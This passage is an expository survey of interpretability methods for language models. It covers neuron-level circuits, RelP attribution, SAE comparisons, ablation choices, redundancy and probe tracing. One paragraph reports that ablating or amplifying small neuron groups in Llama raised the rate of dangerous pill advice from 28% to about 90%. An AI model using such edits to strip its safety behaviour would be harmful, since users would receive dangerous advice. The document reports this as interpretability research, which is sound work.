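The measure m is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of its other form. The team scores every unit's contribution to m on 300 pairs, takes the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and tests it on 40 new pairs. A neuron counts as a separate unit at each token position.

To test a circuit, the team applies mean ablation to every unit outside it. Let m(C) be the result with only the circuit C intact, m(rest) the result with only the other units intact, m(M) the full model's result, and m(∅) the result with every unit ablated. Two scores follow:

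faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the verb's lead is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If it is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If it is 1.4 with the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. Despite its name, completeness should be low, because a score of 0 means that the remaining units don't raise the lead at all without the circuit. A circuit with an exact duplicate elsewhere in the model could score 1 on both measures.

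When the candidates for a circuit are MLP neurons, the attention heads keep running. A faithful circuit of neurons therefore explains what the MLPs add, taking attention as given.

### Hidden neurons instead of MLP outputs

Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of a layer, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. They applied their SAEs to attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and compared them with neurons from the same locations. The comparison included no hidden MLP neurons.

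Arora's team tested the MLP's hidden neurons and output coordinates separately, scoring both with Integrated Gradients. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar scores, even though each layer of Llama has 3.5 times as many hidden neurons as output coordinates. This fits the argument that a nonlinearity gives individual neurons a meaning that output coordinates lack. Hidden neurons also had more extreme scores, so fewer neurons made up the same total. The top hidden neurons were spread across the model's depth, while the top output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

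So the older work compared SAE features with a poor choice of neuron, but hidden neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features.

### RelP

The team closed the remaining gap by replacing Integrated Gradients with RelP, short for relevance patching, which it had developed at about the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*. Where Integrated Gradients averages many gradients, RelP runs the model normally and then calculates a single gradient, with the main nonlinear steps frozen at the values they took on that input:

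| Operation | What RelP treats as constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The number that divides the residual stream |
| Activation function x · σ(x) | The factor σ(x) |
| Attention | The weights that determine how much each token contributes |

If v and v′ are a neuron's values on the two sentences of a pair, its score is

score = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v, with the gradient taken in the frozen model

Freezing leaves one nonlinearity in place. A hidden neuron in Llama has the value

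a = σ(g) × g × u

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the MLP's input. With σ(g) frozen, doubling the input still doubles both g and u, so a becomes four times as large. Suppose σ(g) is 0.9, g is 2 and u is 5, so a is 9. The contribution through g is 2 × 0.9 × 5 = 9 and the contribution through u is 5 × 0.9 × 2 = 9, for a total of 18, twice the neuron's actual value. The half rule therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication. Without it, a path through ten MLPs would get about a thousand times too much credit.

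With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons, less than 0.05% of those at a single token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The team used the frozen model only to choose the neurons and ran the tests on the original model. RelP also needs one backward pass, while the team's version of Integrated Gradients used ten. RelP only slightly improved circuits of SAE features on MLP outputs and did not improve those on the residual stream, which is why neurons then performed about as well as SAE features.

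Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had more direct evidence that the scores are accurate. They replaced components' values with those from a paired sentence, measured the actual change in the output, and compared it with the predictions. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for an ordinary gradient. However, they summed the scores over all coordinates of each output, so the test covers whole layers, not single neurons. RelP's advantage also varies with the task. When Arora's team scored connections between whole attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1, RelP did no better on average than a gradient method without the freezing.

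The kind of neuron probably mattered more than the score used. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also repeated the Pythia-70M experiment, apparently with the same kind of neuron as Marks and colleagues, and still needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half the performance.

### Error terms

SAE circuits have a further advantage in these comparisons because Marks and colleagues let them include an SAE's error term, the part of a layer's activity that the SAE fails to reproduce, as a single unit. Each error term is an entire vector, and nobody knows what it represents. In the SAEs they used, the error terms accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for the MLPs and attention did less damage, so the SAE circuits depended partly on activity that the dictionary had failed to explain.

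Arora's team followed the same counting rule, so thousands of unexplained coordinates in an SAE error term could count as one feature. Circuits of neurons have no error terms, so the neurons did better than the equal circuit sizes suggest. However, the team tested only one set of SAEs for Llama, and none trained on the hidden activations themselves, so a different dictionary might still give smaller circuits.

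### Unpaired sentences and other models

For most behaviours, there is no matching sentence that differs in only one respect. The team therefore also scored neurons without the paired sentence, multiplying each neuron's whole value by the gradient as if its value in the paired sentence were zero. Hidden neurons again gave much smaller circuits than the other choices of neuron, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than Integrated Gradients. Both results held whether the final test used mean ablation or zero ablation. The experiment's measure, m, still relied on pairs because it compares the two forms of the verb.

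The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In both models, circuits made of hidden neurons were much smaller than those made of MLP outputs, by a factor of about 100 in the 2B model, and were close in size to those made of SAE features. In the 2B model, increasing the SAE dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference to circuit size.

A circuit with few neurons can still be complex. The team also scored the connections between the top 1,000 neurons, with up to 500,000 possible connections per example. Reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 of them.

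### From Dallas to Austin

In the other main experiment, the team asks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers at Anthropic had used a dictionary method to trace how another model answers this kind of question, and found separate steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

Arora's team first excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task. They scored the rest by their contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that supplied at least 0.5% of the total. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The team read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, picked 23 and sorted them into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups from the dictionary study.

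To test the groups, the team multiplied each group's activity by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. The team chose the multiplier for each group, which makes it easier to find an effect. Random groups of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

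The team varied the activity of a single neuron in layer 23 from zero to twice its normal level on all 50 questions in the dataset. In most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This tests an individual channel, unlike steering with a whole feature.

*ADAG*, a follow-up by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), removes much of the human choice. An algorithm groups neurons that respond to similar input words and affect similar output words, and language models label the groups. The researchers then set each group to zero separately. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without a group linked to naming capitals, it answers "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Without a group linked to Dallas and Texas, the probability of "Austin" falls to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect when removed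 individually.

### Small circuits and dense features

These results are consistent with the evidence that most features are spread over many neurons, because a circuit explains one output measure, whereas a feature's decoder weights describe everything the feature adds to a layer. Suppose a feature for plural subjects puts weight on 1,000 neurons, and only 20 of them write anything that separates "have" from "has". The circuit needs only those 20, even though the feature is dense. A list of the neurons behind a behaviour is therefore not a list of the neurons in any dictionary feature, even one whose label matches the behaviour.

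Belonging to a circuit does not give a neuron a single meaning either. In the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 30 is positive after names joined by "and", such as "Chen and Sandino", and negative on plural words in German and Ukrainian. Such a neuron can do a consistent job across 300 English sentences built to the same pattern, and those sentences are unlikely to reveal the different jobs it does elsewhere.

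### Aiming the score at a feature

The same method could be used to trace a feature, however. Arora's team already uses RelP to score one neuron's effect on another, by taking the gradient of the second neuron's value instead of the gradient of a logit. With the loading z_l of feature l as the target, the score would be

score of neuron i for feature l = a_i × ∂z_l/∂a_i

again with the gradient taken in the frozen model. If the SAE reads the output of the same MLP, no nonlinear step lies between the neuron and the SAE's encoder. While the feature is active, and if its encoder has the standard form, the score is simply

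a_i × (e · v_i)

This is the "amount written" in the PISCES example, so it would rank neuron D first and neuron A last. For a feature in the residual stream, the same calculation could rank neurons from every earlier layer. It could count only the direct route to the feature or also include routes through other MLPs, depending on whether those MLPs are frozen as well.

The gradient is zero when the feature is off, so the encoder's reading before the threshold would be a better target. A list of neurons would also leave out what attention and the token embedding contribute to a residual-stream feature. A researcher could check the results with the same two scores as before, using the loading as m. They would keep the top neurons, ablate the rest and measure how much of the loading remains. A high score would confirm that those neurons build the feature, but not that the model's output depends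 on it.

### The case for dictionaries

A small circuit is of limited use if nobody can tell what its neurons do. Crowdworkers who rated units for Marks and colleagues found SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons. Features also worked better for editing. In one test, the researchers tried to stop a classifier from relying on gender to identify professions. Accuracy on professions rose from 61.9% to 75.5% when they ablated neurons and to 88.5% when they ablated features. The neurons in this test again seem to be neurons in the broad sense, so hidden neurons might have done better.

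Labels for hidden neurons can be badly misleading. Arora's team also traced addition problems and found a neuron whose contribution almost perfectly separated sums ending in 7 from all others. Its automatic label was about the format of years in texts on US presidents. Such labels are based on the text that activates a neuron most, and that text may have little to do with the neuron's role in a given task. In ADAG, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

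Describing neurons by their role in a circuit may help. The researchers tested labels for hand-made groups of neurons in the Dallas circuit by having another model use each label to predict the group's effects on the output. The correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.81 for labels written by a language model and 0.65 for labels written by a human expert. But these labels describe what groups of neurons do on one set of questions, not what each neuron does in general.

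Dictionaries are also better at isolating narrow concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looked for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most activated the chosen dictionary feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. The figure for neurons was close to zero, although they still detected the phrases very accurately. A neuron can evidently detect a phrase well while responding more strongly to something else.

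The same paper found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but that its weaker ones are more mixed. It also found that many transcoder features nearly copy a single neuron, reading from and writing to almost the same directions. In late layers, these copies made up roughly half or more of all feature activity in most of the 13 transcoders tested. The neuron behind such a feature is easy to find. But in the layer of Gemma 3 4B where the researchers compared firing rates, the typical copy fired only about a third as often as its neuron, so ablating the neuron would also affect many contexts where the feature is inactive.

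### How far a template reaches

The verb task makes a small circuit easier to find. Every sentence of a given kind has the same structure, so mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common, including any signal that a verb should come next. The measure compares two forms of one verb. The 200 neurons therefore explain how the MLPs help the model choose between "have" and "has", but other neurons may be responsible for the model producing a verb at all.

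*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) concludes that circuits currently seem to depend on the prompt template, and recommends testing claims about a task's circuit on other wordings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites similar results for a task about who receives an object. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes cases in which replacing the examples with equivalent ones also produced a substantially different circuit.

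*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. It measures the circuit's faithfulness on the second version and compares it with the faithfulness of a circuit found on that version. A shortfall counts only if it is larger than the variation expected from drawing a new set of test prompts. This test would suit the verb task well. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like" overlapped considerably, but that both overlapped less with the circuits for the other two kinds of sentence. Arora's team averaged its scores over all four kinds, which doesn't show whether the same neurons handle them.

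Some evidence comes from less uniform text. ADAG traced Llama's responses to about 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes gets it to give dangerous advice about taking pills. On the original prompt, 28% of responses were harmful. Setting one group of 13 neurons to zero raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of another group of 23 raised it to 90%. The 13 neurons respond to the word "pills" and seem to steer the model towards a safe answer. Setting them to zero also increased the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%, so they probably have other uses.

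## What ablation can and cannot show about a channel

Ablation has been the main check on most lists of channels so far. An ablation gives a separate result for each input, and studies usually report the average. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) worked out what that average depends on. They studied SAE features, but the algebra applies to anything with a value and a gradient, including a channel.

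Suppose a channel has the value h on some input, and g is the gradient of the output with respect to the channel. To first order, setting the channel to zero changes the output by −hg. With E for the average over inputs,

average change = −E[hg] = −(E[h]E[g] + Cov(h, g))

The covariance, Cov(h, g), is positive if the output tends to be more sensitive to the channel when the channel's value is high, and negative if the reverse is true. Scores based on activity alone leave out this term, as does the product of the channel's average activity and its average gradient.

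For example, suppose a channel behaves as follows on two equally common inputs:

| | h | g | Change when set to 0 | Change when set to its average, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 4 | −1 | +4 | +1 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | +1 |
| Average | 3 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Zeroing the channel raises the output by 1 on average, because E[hg] is (−4 + 2)/2 = −1. E[h]E[g] makes the channel look irrelevant, because the average gradient is zero and so the product is too. The average increase of 1 combines larger effects of +4 and −2.

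With mean ablation, the term E[h]E[g] cancels and only the covariance remains, provided the replacement is the average over the same inputs. If the gradient is the same on every input, mean ablation raises the output on some inputs and lowers it on others, and these changes average to zero. The verb task avoids this problem because its measure is the correct verb's lead over the incorrect one. A neuron that favours "are" increases this lead on plural sentences and reduces it on singular ones, so its gradient changes sign along with its value.

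Guo and colleagues tested their account on four language models, using one residual-stream SAE for each and tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They zeroed one feature at a time and recorded the change in the log-probability of the answer. They compared this change with two predictions, one from gradients and one from a linear probe. Their linear probe was a regression of the output on the feature's activity at the last token.

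| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the covariance is larger than E[h]E[g] | 52% | 34% | 39% | 17% |
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with the actual change, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Average error, each prompt's own gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
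| Average error, average gradient | 0.054 | 0.115 | 0.091 | 0.032 |

The gradient nearly always predicted the direction of the change, but predicted its size less well in the Gemma models. The probe did worse than chance mainly because it predicts no change when a feature is inactive at the last token, which counts as wrong. The last two rows test the covariance more directly, since a prediction from the average gradient leaves it out. Leaving out the covariance roughly doubled the error in GPT-2 and nearly quadrupled it in Llama, but raised it by only 11% to 19% in the Gemma models.

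The percentages in the first row may not hold for channels. Guo and colleagues show that the covariance tends to be large when a unit's activity varies a lot relative to its average. A feature that takes the same value on 1% of inputs and is otherwise zero has a standard deviation about ten times its average. The standard deviation only equals the average for a channel that follows the same pattern but is active on half of inputs. The covariance should therefore usually matter less for channels that are active most of the time, unless their average gradient is close to zero.

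### Redundant channels

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, and zeroing a channel can be a large one. Suppose two channels both have the value 3, and the output is the larger of the two, y = max(h₁, h₂). The table compares this with an output that is their average and one that is the smaller of the two:

| Channels left | Larger value | Average | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
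| Channel 1 only | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Channel 2 only | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, removing either channel alone changes nothing, while removing both eliminates the output. Someone who ablated the channels one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Gradients can also mislead here. If channel 1 were at 3.1, its gradient would be 1 and the predicted drop from removing it would be 3.1, but the actual drop would be 0.1. Channel 2's gradient would be 0, although it could supply almost the whole output alone.

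The best evidence of redundancy in language models comes from attention heads. GPT-2 Small has three heads that copy a name into the answer on one well-studied task, and eight known backups that take over when those three are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the other 141 heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. In this ranking, a backup places above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure rises to 94% when heads are ranked by how much their effect grows after the three main heads are removed.

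Compensation can also come from components that normally oppose the output. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more are removed, the backup response grows, and heads that usually suppress copying gradually stop doing so. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites work by Rushing and Nanda that attributes such self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a sparse set of "anti-erasure" neurons. An ablation therefore measures a channel's contribution minus whatever the rest of the network makes up for.

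Removing several channels together can reveal redundancy, but there are too many possible sets to test them all. A layer of 512 channels has about 131,000 pairs, and an MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has about 103 million. Researchers therefore choose sets from a ranking, which usually scores each channel separately, and redundancy distorts those scores. Ranking the remaining channels again after each removal, as Muizz and colleagues do for image classifiers, should help.

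A successful set ablation also doesn't show which channels in the set mattered. One test is to remove the whole set and then restore one channel at a time. If the output is the larger of two channels' values, restoring either channel recovers it fully, while restoring an idle channel has no effect. But if the output is the smaller of the two values, restoring only one channel also has no effect, even though the output depends on both.

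### Necessary and sufficient channels

The table of two channels shows why a channel can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats the three cases as logic gates. Taking the larger value behaves like an OR gate, taking the smaller value like an AND gate, and taking the average like an "adder", in which each channel has its own effect.

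Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), distinguish two experiments that use a normal input and an altered one. In "noising", researchers run the normal input but give some components their values from the altered input, to test whether those components are necessary. In "denoising", they run the altered input and restore some components' normal values, to test whether those components are sufficient. Both detect adders, but noising one component at a time finds AND gates and misses OR gates, while denoising does the opposite. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore combines the two.

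The order in which a search tests channels can also change its result. Suppose a program permanently removes any channel whose removal has no effect. With the larger-value output, if it starts with channel 1, it removes that channel, then finds that it must keep channel 2, and reports only channel 2. If it starts with channel 2, it reports only channel 1. Each reported circuit is sufficient but omits part of what the intact network uses.

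A single neuron can pass a sufficiency test even when the network needs other components to produce its value. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that recognises the words "Nobel" and "Peace" using an attention head and a later neuron. Noising shows that the circuit needs both words, the head, and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring its normal value also restores the result of everything the earlier components did.

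*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a set of components "the mechanism" just because changing them changes behaviour, since other sets might work equally well. Calling the components necessary also means that, for a particular input, the output would have been different without them. An average over inputs can't establish this for every input.

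An intervention can even work through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes such a counterexample from earlier work, and a two-channel version is easy to construct. Suppose channel 1 is 2 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but has no effect on the output. The output equals the value of channel 2, which is 0 whether or not the concept is present.

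One direction raises both channels equally. Transferring the activity along this direction from an input with the concept to one without it sets both channels to 1, and the output rises to 1. The direction tracks the concept and changes the output, yet the network never used it to do so. Transferring either channel alone would not change the output.

### Choosing the replacement value

Neither experiment is neutral about what takes the place of a removed value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value from the model's point of view. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* measures how far a replacement pushes a unit between its values on two contrasting inputs. If m is the midpoint of those values and Δ is the difference between them, the dose from a replacement value v is

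dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 in plural sentences and 3 in singular ones, so m is 4 and Δ is 2. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, which favours neither form. Setting it to 3 gives a dose of 1, the same as in a real singular sentence. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of 4, which pushes the neuron four times as far towards the singular as a real singular sentence does. Zeroing the neuron to remove information about grammatical number would therefore insert a strong singular signal, which is false when the sentence is plural.

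Mean ablation often disturbs the network less than zero ablation, but the mean may be a value that the channel never takes. A neuron that is at 0 on half of inputs and at 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. Combinations of means can be unrealistic too. Suppose two channels are at 4 and 0 on half of inputs and at 0 and 4 on the rest, and the output is the smaller of the two, so it is always 0 in the intact network. Mean ablation sets both channels to 2, which raises the output to 2, a value that no real input produces.

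Resample ablation replaces a channel's value with its value on another input. The replacement is a value the channel really takes, but it may be unlikely given the other channels' values. Optimal ablation uses the constant that least harms the model's performance, which avoids attributing to the channel harm caused by a badly chosen replacement.

The best choice between zero and mean ablation depends on the question, since mean ablation leaves a channel's average activation in place. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, uses zero ablation and interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head when the alternative is to remove it completely.

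Repeating the test with several replacement values is an easy check. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the value of each neuron it tests in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with that neuron's value on an alternative input, then repeats the experiments with zeros and averages. With zeros, accuracy still fell between 1.9 and 28 times as much within a domain as across domains. The pattern is therefore unlikely to result from one choice of replacement, although the size of the effect may still depend on it.

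### Random and reversed orders

Removing enough channels will damage any network, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Kaixiang Shu, 2026) provides a useful set of controls. Shu marked the tail of a Birman cat in one photograph and reconstructed an image of what each channel in a classifier's last layer held. Each channel's score is the share of its image's energy that falls on the tail.

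Shu then removed channels in descending order of score, in ascending order and in 50 random orders, and averaged the probability of "Birman" over all the test images of that breed:

| Order of removal | 40% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Descending | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Ascending | 0.94 | 0.88 |

A probability of 0.61 after removing the top-scoring 70% of channels is hard to interpret without a baseline. Removing a random 70% typically leaves 0.83, so the choice of channels accounts for a further drop of 0.22. Removing channels in ascending order of score does less damage than random removal. The lowest-scoring channels therefore matter less than average, and the score is informative at both ends. If both orders had done more damage than random removal, a likelier explanation would be that each one removes groups of similar channels together and so eliminates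 redundancy.

These controls support the ranking, but not the claim that the channels represent tails. Shu tested one region in one reference image and reported the probability of one class. The top channels might matter just as much for other cats, or for images in general, and only results for other classes could rule this out. Comparing the ranking with one based on another part of the cat would also help.

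Random channels can also be more or less active than the selected ones. Zeroing a nearly silent channel hardly changes the layer, so zeroing a selected set may do more damage only because it removes more activity. Guo and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each set's effect by the size of the change it made to the layer. Sets of features chosen by gradient still had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, so larger edits did not fully explain the difference.

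Preservation tests need random controls even more. In another experiment, Shu kept only some of the channels in the last layer of ConvNeXt-Base, an image network, and trained a new linear classifier on them. With all 1,024 channels, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 88.2%. With about 100 channels, it was 87.5% whether Shu chose them carefully or at random. With about 20, it was 80.7% for a random set and 82.2% for a selected one. A high score from 100 selected channels would therefore be almost no evidence that the selection was good.

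Redundancy is not always so extensive. In DenseNet-121, another image network, the full layer gave 79.0% accuracy on dog breeds. Keeping only 10% of the channels gave 71.6% for a selected set and 57.6% for random sets. All of these figures come from classifiers trained on the remaining channels, so they measure how much information those channels carry, which may be more than the original classifier uses.

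### Carrying a concept and driving the output

A channel can carry a concept perfectly without affecting the output. Suppose two channels always have the same value, but the network's output depends only on the second. Both channels predict the output equally well, and a new classifier could read the concept from either, but zeroing the first channel doesn't change the output. Guo and colleagues use this case to show why correlations between activity and output can't show what an intervention will do.

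In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two roles in language models. They trained linear probes to detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness from the residual stream. For each prompt, they traced which units raised the probe's score and which raised the logit of the predicted next token. They then ablated the units that appeared in only one of the two traces and checked whether the top next token changed, which they call a flip.

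The ablated units were features of cross-layer transcoders, not channels. A feature in such a transcoder is detected at one layer but can also write to later layers. Ablating it removes all its effects, possibly across several layers, so the results don't identify any individual neurons.

| Model and concept | Probe-only features | Flips | Logit-only features | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 190 | 0% | 347 | 100% |
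| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 203 | 0% | 394 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B, reasoning | 130 | 0% | 539 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | 168 | 25% | 297 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, toxicity | 244 | 0% | 203 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sentiment | 168 | 0% | 289 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, reasoning | 115 | 0% | 372 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, truthfulness | 11 | 0% | 359 | 100% |

For toxicity in Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the top token on any prompt. Removing the logit-only features changed the top token on every prompt but lowered the score only to 101.8. So at least for toxicity, much of what the probe detects can be carried by features that have little effect on the next token.

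The logit-only sets were usually larger, and Palit and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove random sets of the same size. Size can't explain all of the difference in flips, because for toxicity in Llama the probe-only set was larger and still caused none. But the tracing method chose the logit-only features for their contribution to the predicted token, so it is unsurprising that removing hundreds of them changed that token. Flips are also a coarse measure, since the top token's probability could fall from 90% to 50% without counting as a flip.

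The reasoning result for Gemma (0% and 92% flips) is weaker evidence about the concept itself, because the probe's score was negative on every test prompt, so it was detecting an absence of reasoning. In Llama, the truthfulness probe was right only 55.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, and removing its 11 features hardly changed its score.

The separation was also incomplete. Many features appeared in both traces, and removing these shared features changed the top token in 17% to 78% of cases. For truthfulness in Gemma, removing them lowered the probe's score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed the top token in 67% of cases. Features that don't affect the next token may still affect later ones, for example if a model recognises a toxic quotation and comments on it several sentences later.

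Researchers could run the same test on neurons by ranking them once for the probe and once for the logit, then comparing equal-sized sets from each list with random sets. Polysemantic neurons would probably make the two lists overlap more. Ablating them might then change both the concept's score and the output, even if each depended on a different part of the neurons' activity.
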